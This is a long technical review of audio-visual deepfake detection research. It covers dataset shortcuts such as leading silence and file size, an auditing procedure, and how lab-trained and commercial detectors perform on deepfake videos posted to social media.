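With silence in both the training and the test speech, the detector seems to make errors only 1.5% of the time. Removing the silence from both raises this to 6.0%, which is a better estimate of how well it recognises synthetic speech from ASVspoof. The error rate on In-the-Wild is at least 15% in every case, so the silence explains only part of the gap between laboratory speech and speech posted online. The improvement on In-the-Wild from trimming could be due to chance, because that collection has only 54 speakers in each class.

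### Training from random starting points

A silence-only classifier can show that a clue exists, but not that ordinary detectors use it. To test whether they do, Klemt and colleagues built SIMBA, a simple detector with one network for the picture, one for the sound and a final part that combines them. They left out one group of FakeAVCeleb fakes at a time during training and compared SIMBA's AUC on that group before and after trimming the opening silence.

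They also compared training excerpts that always started at the same point in each clip with excerpts that started at a random point, most of which missed the opening silence. These are the AUCs for a version of SIMBA trained to classify the type of fake.

| Training excerpts | All groups, untrimmed | All groups, trimmed | Voice-only fakes, untrimmed | Voice-only fakes, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
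| Fixed start | 0.952 | 0.795 | 1.000 | 0.537 |
| Random start | 0.939 | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.926 |

The problem is clearest in the voice-only fakes. With a fixed start, SIMBA was almost perfect on untrimmed clips but little better than guessing on trimmed ones. With a random start, it did nearly as well on trimmed clips as on untrimmed ones. The voices evidently contained other usable clues, which the network hadn't learned to rely on when the silence was available.

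Not every version of SIMBA relied on the shortcut. One with a fixed start lost only 3.6 points on the voice-only fakes when it used every fifth frame instead of consecutive ones. Good results from one detector on trimmed clips therefore don't show that the dataset is free of the shortcut, because another detector trained on the same clips may still depend on the silence.

DeepSpeak's first version has a weaker form of the problem. Most of its clips, real and fake, begin with some silence, and the lengths of these silences are fairly balanced between the two groups, except that very short ones are most common in the lip-sync fakes made with Wav2Lip and Video Retalking. Trimming the silence lowered the AUC of one fixed-start version of SIMBA from 0.994 to 0.943 on the Wav2Lip fakes and from 0.974 to 0.892 on the Retalking fakes. Random starts removed most of this effect as well.

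Random starts are easy to add to most detectors, but they help only with clues at the beginning of a clip, not with differences in volume or compression that last throughout. Smeu and colleagues propose training on real clips alone, so the detector never sees a labelled fake and can't learn what distinguishes the fakes in one dataset. It also can't learn a generator's typical mistakes, which is a drawback when those mistakes are common in posted fakes.

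### Keeping a generator out of training

Klemt and colleagues found another way in which FakeAVCeleb scores can mislead. When researchers leave one type of fake out of training to test a detector on it, the usual division of the dataset keeps some of the same material in training. It counts Wav2Lip fakes with real sound and Wav2Lip fakes with cloned sound as separate types, so a detector tested on one has already been trained on the same redrawn mouths in the other. It also separates plain Wav2Lip fakes from those that combine Wav2Lip with a face swap, and it omits plain face swaps with real sound.

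Their replacement has two levels:

- **Method splits** hold out everything made with one picture generator, whatever the soundtrack. FakeAVCeleb has four such groups: Wav2Lip, FSGAN, Faceswap, and real footage with a cloned voice. DeepSpeak's first version has five.
- **Family splits** hold out a whole kind of manipulation. One covers lip-sync fakes, including those that combine lip-sync with a face swap, and the other covers fakes that change the entire face.

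On the new splits, every detector tested did worst on Faceswap fakes with real sound, which the old protocol had left out. SIMBA's versions had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.88 on the Faceswap group and at least 0.99 on the Wav2Lip group.

The method splits still leave a gap in audio because FakeAVCeleb has only one voice cloner. Holding out the 500 voice-only fakes leaves 10,000 other clips with the same cloner in the training data, so a good score on the voice-only group is weak evidence that a detector can catch fakes from an unfamiliar one. Testing unfamiliar cloners requires a second dataset.

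### File size divided by duration

Some clues can be found without opening the video. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, tried to tell real videos from fake ones using only file size. They examined data from FakeAVCeleb, DFDC and the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge, a competition based on AV-Deepfake1M.

Their simplest score treats a larger file as more likely to be fake. Since longer videos also produce larger files, they then divided by duration:

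n = s / l,

where s is the file size in megabytes and l is the length in seconds. Suppose a real 12-second clip takes up 1.2 MB and a fake 6-second clip takes up 0.9 MB. The real file is larger, but the fake uses 0.15 MB per second against 0.10, so dividing by duration puts the two in the right order. The result is simply the file's average bitrate in different units.

They also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on size and duration as separate inputs. The table gives the AUCs.

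| Dataset | Size alone | Size per second | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M challenge, validation set | 0.701 | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| AV-Deepfake1M challenge, test set | not reported | 0.915 | 0.909 |
| FakeAVCeleb | 0.663 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| DFDC | 0.500 | not reported | not reported |

The FakeAVCeleb test set has only 70 real and 70 fake videos, so its AUCs could be off by six points or more, though they would still be well above chance. For DFDC, a plot of file size against duration shows no obvious separation between real and fake videos. Measuring how well file size per second separates them would be stronger evidence, since dividing by duration made such a difference on the other datasets.

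The cause is unknown. The makers of both affected datasets edited existing videos and saved them again, perhaps at a higher bitrate than the originals, but Astrid and Foteinopoulou didn't test this. Audio settings or the complexity of the picture could also contribute.

It is also unclear whether ordinary detectors benefit from differences in file size. A detector that receives decoded frames and sound doesn't have access to the file size. But if the fakes are larger because they were compressed less, or compressed twice, the decoded picture may contain traces of that. Astrid and Foteinopoulou suggest re-encoding the clips under controlled conditions, or comparing detectors on real and fake clips with matching file properties. Until somebody does this, the evidence that file size inflates detectors' scores is weaker than the evidence that silence does, since trimming the silence lowered the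 scores.

The pattern also carries over between datasets. A logistic regression trained on FakeAVCeleb had an AUC of 0.865 on AV-Deepfake1M, and one trained on AV-Deepfake1M had an AUC of 0.849 on FakeAVCeleb. Both datasets also have the opening silence. Training on one and testing on the other is therefore a poor way to expose these shortcuts, because a detector that relies on them can still score well.

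### Giving real and fake clips the same processing

Raza and colleagues designed MOZAIC to remove as many of these differences as they could. Each source clip appears in all four combinations of real and fake audio and video, with the same final encoding, so a detector cannot infer the label from the person or the compression settings.

The researchers dealt with timing separately. MOZAIC runs at 25 frames per second with 16,000 audio samples per second, so each frame lasts exactly 640 samples and the picture and sound have the same length. Every soundtrack begins with 50 milliseconds of silence and a 10-millisecond fade-in. They also removed the text in each file that identifies the encoding software version.

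Fake voices posed a harder problem because a detector could learn to recognise the vocoder used to make them instead of the change of speaker. Raza and colleagues converted voices with Seed-VC, which uses a vocoder called BigVGAN. They therefore passed the real voices through BigVGAN as well, keeping the speaker's identity, and labelled the result "real", so that both classes contain traces of the vocoder.

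Whether MOZAIC's control is the right choice depends on what a detector is for. Vocoder traces are a fair sign of synthetic speech, and a developer who wants to catch voice clones posted online may want the detector to use them. The control prevents this, which is useful for research into how detectors recognise a changed voice but could make the test harder than real use. The release also includes the original voices without vocoder processing, so developers can test with and without the control.

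To check whether obvious clues remained, the researchers trained linear classifiers on statistics of the files, the picture and the sound, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. After the adjustments, no classifier had an AUC above 0.57. The AUC for the start of the sound fell from 0.74 to 0.57, and the AUC for the vocoder clue fell from 0.83 in a pilot version to 0.50. Brightness and colour also fell to 0.50.

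MOZAIC is cleaner than the older datasets by these results, but it may still have shortcuts. A linear probe can find only simple patterns in the statistics it receives, whereas a large network can combine many faint ones. According to the dataset's documentation, generated video still compresses differently from camera footage, and the voice converter leaves a trace in the sound. Some of these differences may be legitimate evidence of forgery, and it is hard to separate that evidence from shortcuts.

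Clip length also gives away part of the answer in one of MOZAIC's tasks, which asks how a video was made. One of the three picture generators, Wan2.2-Animate, produced only three-second clips. The researchers tested 12 general-purpose AI models that accept video, and all of them scored 5 to 8 percentage points higher on six-second clips. The longer clips seemed easier only because none of them came from Wan2.2-Animate. After the researchers removed that generator's clips, the difference was between −1.2 and +2.0 points.

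The same AI models did badly at identifying which track was fake. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 35.6% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly identified 43.6% of the picture-only fakes but only 7.5% of the voice-only ones. Another model, Ola, was 32.5% accurate, mainly because it gave the same answer for 96% of clips and that answer was right for a third of them.

Detectors trained on MOZAIC did far better, and the best was 98.4% accurate on the whole test set. However, its accuracy depended on which generators it had seen in training. On face swaps and clips with real video, it fell from 98.6% to 78.3% when the face-swap generator was left out. Leaving out either of the other two generators lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but both are versions of Wan2.2 that redraw the whole frame, so the detector could still learn from one when the other was missing.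 Leaving out both at once would be a fairer test.

Removing known shortcuts makes a score easier to trust, but it doesn't teach a detector to recognise unfamiliar fakes. Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection*, using features from networks trained on unlabelled recordings. Their detectors focused on meaningful parts of a clip rather than the opening silence, but still struggled on fakes collected online.

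### Clues in scraped collections

Collecting fakes from social media avoids laboratory processing, but it can introduce other shortcuts. If most of the fakes come from TikTok and most of the real clips from YouTube, a detector can learn to recognise each platform's compression.

Suppose 80% of the fakes but only 30% of the real clips come from one platform. A program that labelled everything from that platform "fake" and everything else "real" would have an AUC of 0.75 without examining any faces. The same can happen with language if a collector finds fakes mostly in English and real clips in many languages. It can also happen with topic. A detector trained on fake investment adverts and genuine news could learn to associate talk of money with fakes, and then flag a real interview with a banker.

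Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much platform, language or topic inflates detection scores on scraped deepfake video. The closest evidence concerns silence in speech. Fakes in the In-the-Wild dataset start with a median of 0.24 seconds of silence, while its real recordings start with none, according to Elabid and Arar. They didn't train a detector on that difference, but it shows that posted material can contain a clue to the label even when no laboratory has processed it.

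A video's topic is a difficult case because it may be a useful clue in practice. If most videos of a certain celebrity recommending a cryptocurrency are fake, a platform has good reason to check them first. But the topic isn't evidence that someone altered the video, and forgers can change it. Developers should therefore keep information about the topic separate from the detector's score.

Collecting real and fake videos from the same platforms, as Xie and colleagues did, removes much of the problem of accidental clues. The best match for a fake would be a real video from the same platform and month, in the same language and on a similar subject.

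### An audit in six steps

The checks that take the least computation come first, and the early ones need no video network. Each check that involves training a model uses the dataset's own training and test sets, provided no person appears in both.

1. **Train a classifier on metadata alone.** Give it the file size, duration, size per second, bitrate, frame rate, resolution and codecs. Leave out file and folder names, which often contain the label, as MOZAIC's do. Then try each property separately to find out which one matters. If the classes are very unequal, give the rarer class more weight. On FakeAVCeleb, one of Astrid and Foteinopoulou's classifiers had an AUC of 0.41 without weighting and 0.85 with it, so an unweighted check could have missed the problem.

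2. **Measure silence and loudness.** Record the silence at both ends of each clip and its average volume, and see how well these predict the label. Try several definitions of silence, since a coarse one can miss a gap of 25 milliseconds. Next, remove the same short opening from the picture and sound of every clip and test the detector again. Cutting a fixed amount is safer than using software that trims only what it considers silent. In one of Elabid and Arar's stricter settings, a rule to protect short recordings left 4.7% of real In-the-Wild files untrimmed but only 1.8% of fakes, which could itself become a clue.

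3. **Compare resolution and codec, then match them.** If these properties differ between real and fake clips, test the detector on a subset in which they don't. Re-encoding everything with the same settings is easier, but a fall in the score is then hard to interpret, because compression also removes genuine traces of forgery. Re-encoding may not hide the fact that the fakes went through an extra round of compression either. When building a new dataset, it is better to put the real clips through every step except the forgery itself.

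4. **Look for the same people in different sets.** Compare the identifiers, then use face and voice recognition to look for matches that the identifiers miss. VoxCeleb2 lists one person under two identifiers, and Raza and colleagues found both in MOZAIC. They happened to fall in the training set, so they did no harm to the test. For face swaps, check both the person in the original footage and the person whose face replaced theirs.

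5. **Train one detector on the picture and another on the sound.** Then test each on clips whose fake track it can't examine. A sound-only detector should do no better than guessing when it compares real clips with face swaps that keep their original soundtrack. If it does better, it is using something other than a fake voice. Also compare both detectors with one that uses picture and sound together. In Klemt and colleagues' tests between FakeAVCeleb and DeepSpeak, two picture-only detectors beat the audio-visual ones on average, even after the researchers gave them an AUC of 0.5 on voice-only fakes. A high average on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that a detector makes good use of the sound.

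6. **For scraped data, predict the label from the source.** Train a classifier on the platform, language, upload date and account type, and another on the transcript. Then calculate the detector's AUC separately within each platform and language. If it is 0.85 overall but about 0.70 within every platform, the detector is probably getting much of its score from recognising where a clip came from. Small groups will give unreliable figures, so a collector may need to add real or fake clips from some platforms before this check can settle anything.

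## Testing lab-trained detectors on social media video

An audit can rule out known shortcuts, but to find out how well a detector works on social media video, researchers have to run it on videos that people posted. The best-known such test uses Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of clips that users had flagged as possibly fake.

### Published detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024

Chandra and colleagues chose their detectors before running any tests and dropped none because of its results. They ran each with its developers' released weights and preprocessing. Of the visual detectors, GenConViT combines two common kinds of image network, FTCN looks for irregular changes over time, and Styleflow tracks how a compact description of the face varies from frame to frame. The researchers also ran three audio-only detectors and the only two open-source audio-visual detectors they could find with working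 code, AVF and FGI.

| Detector | Examines | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Picture | 0.96 | 0.63 | 50% | 31% |
| FTCN | Picture | 0.87 | 0.50 | 34% | 33% |
| Styleflow | Picture | 0.95 | 0.51 | 43% | 39% |
| AVF | Both | 0.945 (FakeAVCeleb), 0.87 (KoDF) | 0.58 | not reported | not reported |
| FGI | Both | 0.845 (FakeAVCeleb), 0.98 (DFDC) | 0.42 | not reported | not reported |
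| AASIST | Sound | 1.00 | 0.43 | 51% | 63% |
| RawNet2 | Sound | 0.99 | 0.53 | 39% | 36% |
| P3 | Sound | 1.00 | 0.58 | 100% | 100% |

FTCN flagged fakes and real clips at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were worth no more than a coin toss. P3 called everything fake. (The paper lists FTCN's recall as 0.67 but its miss rate as 0.66, and the two should add up to 1. Its precision and F1 fit a recall of 0.34, which is the figure in the table.)

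According to the paper's summary, AUC fell by a relative 50% for video, but the table's three video detectors lost an average of about 41% of their original AUC (GenConViT 34%, FTCN 43% and Styleflow 46%). The audio and image rows do match the summary's figures of 48% and 45%, so the researchers may have revised the video results after writing the summary. The text also gives 0.58 as the highest AUC of any open-source detector, although the table lists 0.63 for GenConViT.

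Relative drops in AUC are a poor measure because random guessing scores 0.5. The three video detectors averaged 0.93 on their original data, so a 50% drop would leave them worse than guessing. It is more informative to measure how much of a detector's advantage over guessing remains. GenConViT's advantage fell from 0.46 to 0.13, a little over a quarter of the original, and the other two kept almost none of theirs.

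Other researchers got similar numbers, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain these results. On the older Celeb-DF v2 dataset, Chandra and colleagues report 0.87 for FTCN. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) reports 0.89, as do Cascone and colleagues, who used 100 clips. On 50 real and 50 fake videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024, *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports 0.615 for GenConViT, 0.483 for FTCN and 0.509 for Styleflow. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 11 points, but all three scores are within two points of those Chandra and colleagues report.

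The audio-visual detectors did no better than those that examine only the picture. AVF, listed as AVAD in the LipSyncTIMIT results, had an AUC of 0.96 on uncompressed clips there. FGI's AUC of 0.42 means that it tended to rate real clips as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. Dubbed or narrated posts could cause this, but the paper doesn't break down these two detectors' results by type of clip.

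### Commercial systems

Chandra and colleagues also tested six commercial video systems, using the versions available in December 2024. Each query cost money, so they compared all six on part of the dataset and ran only the best three on all of it. The vendors hadn't seen the test data.

The best commercial system was 78% accurate, with an AUC of 0.79 and precision and recall both at 0.77. The second was 66% accurate with an AUC of 0.70. The third was 59% accurate with an AUC of 0.64, about as good as GenConViT, which is free. Contracts prevented the researchers from naming the products, so a buyer can't tell which one was best. Two years of updates may also have changed the order.

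### Later scores

Several teams have since published higher scores on the same benchmark, but many of those scores are for still images or come from models trained on part of the benchmark.

For video, the highest score seems to be an AUC of 0.822, which Miyachi and Uys (2026) report in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* for the April 2026 version of a product from their own company, BitMind. BitMind runs an ongoing competition where some participants supply fakes from new generators and others submit detectors, and it builds its product from the winning entries. The test used 814 video clips and did not analyze their audio.

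Miyachi and Uys say they did no training on Deepfake-Eval-2024. However, BitMind's detector is trained on material that the company continually collects from the web, and the benchmark's clips had circulated publicly. They checked their training data for copies of clips from several other benchmarks, but don't list Deepfake-Eval-2024 among those they checked. They treat the detector's lead over the best commercial system from 2024 as marginal at most, since the 95% interval for its score runs from 0.791 to 0.848. At its standard threshold, the detector was 73% accurate, five percentage points below that system.

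Mylonas and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Improving Generalization in Deepfake Detection with Face Foundation Models and Metric Learning*, started with a network pretrained on 3.3 million real faces and trained it to detect deepfakes from the picture alone, using five laboratory datasets, including FakeAVCeleb. Its AUC averaged 0.96 on held-out clips from those datasets but was 0.57 on Deepfake-Eval-2024, so more laboratory data and a better starting network evidently weren't enough to make the detector generalize.

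For images, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% accuracy in *Revisiting Simple Baselines For In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* after training on 60% of the benchmark's images. Chandra and colleagues had reached 63% with a similar approach and the same training share. Castaneda and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training settings, so commercial image detectors, at 82%, had led partly because the earlier model was less well tuned.

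| Tested by | What they tested | Trained on part of the benchmark? | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Best commercial video system, 2024 | No, according to the researchers | 0.79 | 78% |
| Mylonas and Papadopoulos | Their own video detector | No | 0.57 | 56% (balanced) |
| Miyachi and Uys | Their company's video detector | No, but copies are possible | 0.82 | 73% |
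| Miyachi and Uys | Their company's image detector | No, but copies are possible | 0.92 | 86% |
| Castaneda and colleagues | Their own image detector | Yes, 60% of the images | 0.89 | 81% |

Comparisons of audio detectors need similar care. *WaveSP-Net* (2025) trained its speech detector on the benchmark's own audio before testing it there, so its scores can't be compared with those of off-the-shelf detectors.

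### How many alarms would be right

Even the best of these systems would mostly raise false alarms if a platform ran it on every upload. If p is the share of clips that are fake, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

The best commercial video system had a recall of 77%. Its precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 21%, if it returned an answer for every clip. If the rate were 20% and 1 clip in 100 were fake, the system would flag 77 fakes and 1,980 real clips in every 10,000, so fewer than 4% of the clips it flagged would be fake.

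The same calculation for other detectors, with each one's recall and false alarm rate on Deepfake-Eval-2024, gives the following results per 10,000 clips.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT, off the shelf | 50% | 31% | 50 | 3,069 | 1.6% |
| Best commercial system, 2024 | 77% | 20% (illustrative) | 77 | 1,980 | 3.7% |
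| BitMind, standard threshold | 58% | 14% | 58 | 1,362 | 4.1% |
| BitMind, strict threshold | 24% | 1% | 24 | 99 | 19% |

When 1% of clips are fake, a moderator reviewing the clips GenConViT flags would find fakes barely more often than by picking clips at random. With BitMind's strict setting, a far larger share of the flagged clips are fake, but the detector misses three quarters of the fakes. A detector that catches 77% of fakes would have to wrongly flag less than 0.8% of real clips for half of its flags to be correct.

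False alarms might be rarer on everyday posts than on the benchmark clips, which people had already doubted were real. At a fact-checking desk where half the submitted clips are fake, about 79% of the clips the commercial system flagged would be fake.

### Platform clips in DeepFake-MIX

DeepFake-MIX provides a second test on posted video. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* reports results for eight picture-only detectors on the dataset's social media clips, and all eight did worse than on their usual benchmarks. The accuracy of LAA-Net, which searches for small flawed areas of the face, dropped from 99% to 69%. Detectors trained on the newer laboratory collection DF40 also declined sharply.

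These results agree with those from Deepfake-Eval-2024 but are harder to interpret. The paper reports accuracy without giving the proportion of real to fake clips, and 69% could be poor or fairly good depending on that proportion. It also doesn't report AUC, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from a poorly chosen threshold.

### DeepSpeak in both directions

DeepSpeak has no captions, cuts, music or second speakers, yet older detectors fail on it too. Barrington and colleagues tested the published versions of FreqNet, two GenConViT models, and LipFD, which compares lip movements with sound, on DeepSpeak. They then trained a new copy of each detector on DeepSpeak and ran it on that detector's original test data. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on real clips, then on fakes.

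| Detector | Trained on original data, tested on original | Trained on original data, tested on DeepSpeak | Trained on DeepSpeak, tested on DeepSpeak | Trained on DeepSpeak, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 97% / 88% | 65% / 15% | 77% / 70% | 34% / 27% |
| GenConViT (ED) | 57% / 98% | 89% / 39% | 91% / 91% | 3% / 100% |
| GenConViT (VAE) | 57% / 98% | 89% / 39% | 91% / 96% | 5% / 100% |
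| LipFD | 98% / 69% | 99% / 4% | 72% / 77% | 7% / 89% |

The published detectors classified most of DeepSpeak's fakes as real. DeepSpeak's newer generators are the likely reason, since its clips had no social media features to confuse the detectors, but newer generators can't explain the errors in the reverse direction. Celeb-DF v2, GenConViT's original dataset, has older and cruder fakes than DeepSpeak. After training on DeepSpeak, GenConViT classified at least 95% of the real Celeb-DF clips as fake. Real clips contain no generator traces, so the detector must have been reacting to something else, such as a difference in filming or encoding.

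The sound-only detectors also performed poorly on the collection they were not trained on, but less so when trained on DeepSpeak and tested on ASVspoof. The published version of AASIST, trained on ASVspoof, was 99.5% accurate on that collection and 60% accurate on DeepSpeak. A copy trained on DeepSpeak was 98.8% accurate there and 73% accurate on ASVspoof. RawNet2 and a third detector, RawGAT-ST, showed the same pattern.

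One audio-visual method in the paper transcribes a clip twice, once from the sound and once by automatic lip-reading, and counts how many edits would turn one transcript into the other. If the transcripts differ too much, it labels the clip fake. It classified 65.5% of real clips and 67.9% of fakes correctly. Its accuracy on different types of fake ranged from 43.4% to 99.0%, so a single average doesn't show how well it detects a given type.

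### What could cause the drop

Several things change at once when a detector trained on a laboratory dataset is tested on social media video, so isolating the effect of each change requires a separate comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Newer generators | Make old and new fakes from the same real clips, with the same editing and encoding |
| Captions, cuts, extra faces and music | Add them to existing clips, real and fake alike, and test both versions |
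| Compression | Upload the same clips to a platform and test the copies against the originals |
| Wrong labels | Rescore the detectors on clips whose label rests on a traced original or a fact-check |
| Selection of hard cases | Label a random sample of posts from the same platforms and months, and compare scores |
| Clips a detector can't process | Compare detectors on clips that all of them can process, then count every failure as an error |

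Wrong labels can be ruled out as the main cause with some arithmetic. If a share e of the clips in each class has the wrong label, at random, a detector with a true AUC of A will appear to have an AUC of

A − e(2A − 1).

When two labellers checked the same videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, about 2% of the labels switched between real and fake. Random errors in 2% of labels would lower an AUC of 0.96 to 0.94. About 36% of the labels would have to be wrong to lower it to GenConViT's 0.63. Non-random errors, such as marking the most convincing fakes as real, could lower the AUC more than random ones, but hardly to 0.63.

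Skipped clips probably inflate the scores, because detectors tend to skip clips with small or briefly visible faces, which are likely to be hard to classify. The paper doesn't report how many clips each detector skipped, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect is tiny on Celeb-DF v2, where Cascone and colleagues found that the preprocessing for some detectors rejected one or two of 516 videos for being too short.

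Compression contributes to the drop in AUC, as the upload experiments with Facebook and YouTube showed. But moderate compression lowered the AUC of the image network Xception by only 0.05 on LipSyncTIMIT, so a single ordinary upload is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.33 or more, though repeated or very heavy compression might. The selection of hard cases could also be a large factor, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

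### Evidence for blaming generators

The best evidence comes from tests in which the footage stays roughly the same and the generator changes. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) gives the AUCs of five recent detectors on both versions of DeepSpeak. All five did worse on the newer version:

| Detector | Celeb-DF v2 | DeepSpeak 1.1 | DeepSpeak 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForAda | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.728 |
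| Effort | 0.932 | 0.821 | 0.644 |
| GenD (CLIP) | 0.946 | 0.901 | 0.777 |
| GenD (PE) | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.786 |
| GenD (DINO) | 0.925 | 0.869 | 0.794 |

Effort's AUC was 0.29 lower on DeepSpeak 2.0 than on Celeb-DF v2, even though no captions or platform uploads were involved. That drop is nearly as large as GenConViT's on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The comparison is imperfect because the real recordings in the two versions are encoded differently.

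*Celeb-DF++* (2025) compares 22 generators within one dataset, using detectors trained on the older FaceForensics++. ForAda's AUC was 0.957 on the original Celeb-DF face swaps but 0.511 on SadTalker, which animates a portrait from audio. A CLIP-based detector scored 0.760 on SadTalker but 0.554 on FLOAT, another portrait generator. Changing the generator alone can therefore reduce a detector's performance from excellent to near chance, although which generator does so depends on the detector. MOZAIC's test with an unseen face-swap program supports this finding.

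Better lip-sync is a particular problem for audio-visual detectors. In *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026), AVH-Align had an AUC of 0.285 on TalkingHeadBench, a benchmark of generated talking heads. The paper attributes this score to sound and picture that match too well for a detector that relies on obvious mismatches.

Mylonas and Papadopoulos tested their detector on three collections of online video of different ages. Its AUC was 0.93 on WildDeepfake (2020), 0.83 on a private collection they built with fact-checkers over five years, and 0.57 on Deepfake-Eval-2024. All three contain material from the web, so posting alone can't explain the low score on Deepfake-Eval-2024, the newest.

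But the collections differ in other ways. WildDeepfake supplies pre-cut face sequences, which removes many of the difficulties of edited video. The version of Deepfake-Eval-2024 that Mylonas and Papadopoulos used had 964 fakes and only 112 real clips, about a tenth of the real clips in the full dataset. With so few real clips, the 0.57 score has a margin of error of about five points, and it could be off by more if those clips were unusual.

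Chandra and colleagues' error analysis supports the same explanation. Off-the-shelf GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that looked like the output of a diffusion model, the technology behind most recent video generators. The gap shrank to 5.4% after training on the benchmark.

### Evidence for blaming content

BitMind's video detector had an AUC of 0.936 on a test set that included Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and other generators released well after 2024, and its training had covered those generator families. The same detector scored 0.822 on Deepfake-Eval-2024, whose fakes are older. Something other than the age of the generators must make the posted clips harder, possibly editing, compression or the selection of difficult cases. However, the benchmark contains many face swaps and lip-sync fakes, and BitMind tested its general video detector on it instead of the one it built for faces.

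Detectors don't always fail on unfamiliar generators. *Leveraging large multimodal models for audio-video deepfake detection* (2026) describes a detector built by fine-tuning a general-purpose AI model that accepts video and sound. On MAVOS-DD, a multilingual dataset, it had an AUC of 0.92 on clips whose generator and language were both new to it. This is a much smaller drop in performance than those on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

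False alarms are also hard to attribute to generators. The three off-the-shelf video detectors flagged between 31% and 39% of the real clips in Deepfake-Eval-2024 as fake. GenConViT flagged only about 11% of DeepSpeak's real webcam recordings, so features of posted clips seem to have caused more false alarms. But the same detector flagged 43% of the real clips in Celeb-DF v2, the dataset it was trained on, which weakens this argument. Its false alarm rate evidently varies a lot between datasets, even without social media features.

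The overlay experiments are the most direct evidence, because accuracy fell by 10 to 44 percentage points with no change of generator. However, DeepFake-MIX reports that training with random overlays raised accuracy on platform clips by only about 5%, a small gain compared with LAA-Net's 30-point loss. If overlays were the main cause of the loss, that training should have helped more, unless the artificial overlays differed too much from those in real posts.

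### Weighing the two

Older detectors probably miss fakes more because of new generators than because of the videos' content. Detectors' losses on DeepSpeak and Celeb-DF++ are about as large as on posted video, though that footage has almost none of posted video's complications. Once a detector's training is up to date, content probably explains much of the remaining drop, as BitMind's results suggest, and it is the likelier cause of false alarms. Nobody can yet say what percentage of the drop each causes, because no published test on posted video has varied one while holding the other fixed.

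A two-by-two experiment could separate the effect of a newer generator from the effect of editing. Researchers would take plain and edited versions of real clips and make fakes of each with an old and a new generator. They could then measure how much AUC falls when only the generator changes, when only the editing changes, and when both change, to see whether the combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) applies a similar design to audio. It pairs more than 160 speech generators from 2019 to 2024 with real speech from several settings, and compares error rates by the generator's release year and by the type of real speech.

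## Choosing data for training and testing

New generators and the features of posted video both cause detection errors, so a detector for social media needs training clips that cover both. A developer can use a large set of laboratory fakes, a small set of fakes that people posted, or laboratory fakes processed to resemble posted video. Nobody seems to have compared all three using the same detector and the same posted test videos, so the evidence for each comes from separate experiments.

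### Laboratory fakes in bulk

Laboratory datasets are large and have exact labels, and training on them can help detect other laboratory fakes. *MAVOS-DD* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2025) collected 35,557 real clips from YouTube and made 51,481 fakes in eight languages. As published, the audio-visual detector AVFF had an AUC of 0.54 on this dataset, and fine-tuning on the dataset raised it to 0.97. The fine-tuning also raised AVFF's AUC from 0.48 to 0.95 on BioDeepAV, a smaller collection made with other techniques. TALL, a picture-only detector, rose from 0.49 to 0.82 on BioDeepAV, but a third detector, MRDF, stayed near chance.

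Training on laboratory data has helped much less with detecting deepfakes in videos posted on social media. The detector that Mylonas and Papadopoulos trained on five laboratory datasets did little better than guessing on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

The choice of laboratory clips also matters. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* compares 20 training sets that include the real source clip for every fake with 20 that include none of the source clips. Detectors trained on the paired sets had a higher AUC on validation clips, probably because there were fewer irrelevant differences between real and fake clips for them to learn.

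The same paper compares training data from 2019, 2021 and 2025. A detector trained only on DeepSpeak 2.0, the newest dataset, did well on DeepSpeak but poorly on older datasets, while one trained on FaceForensics++ from 2019 did well across a wider range. The age of DeepSpeak's fakes may not fully explain this difference, because the dataset also contains only webcam recordings. Mixing old and new datasets is safer because old fakes keep circulating.

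### A small set of posted fakes

Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned open-source detectors on 60% of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and tested them on the other 40%. For video, that meant about 1,220 clips for training and 814 for testing.

| Detector | Examines | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy after | Fakes caught after | Real clips flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Picture | 0.63 | 0.82 | 75% | 65% | 17% |
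| FTCN | Picture | 0.50 | 0.71 | 65% | 61% | 30% |
| Styleflow | Picture | 0.51 | 0.56 | 53% | 66% | 61% |
| AASIST | Sound | 0.43 | 0.91 | 84% | 76% | 12% |
| RawNet2 | Sound | 0.53 | 0.88 | 82% | 91% | 33% |
| P3 | Sound | 0.58 | 0.92 | 86% | 82% | 12% |

GenConViT improved a lot with a small amount of data, while Styleflow still flagged real clips almost as often as fakes. These rows are a better guide than the paper's averages. The paper reports an average AUC gain of 57.6% for video, but its three video rows average about 27%. For images, it reports 4.5%, but the rows in its main results average about 15%. The image discrepancy comes from the detector NPR, whose fine-tuned AUC appears as 0.73 in one table and 0.55 in another, though the lower figure fits the paper's text better.

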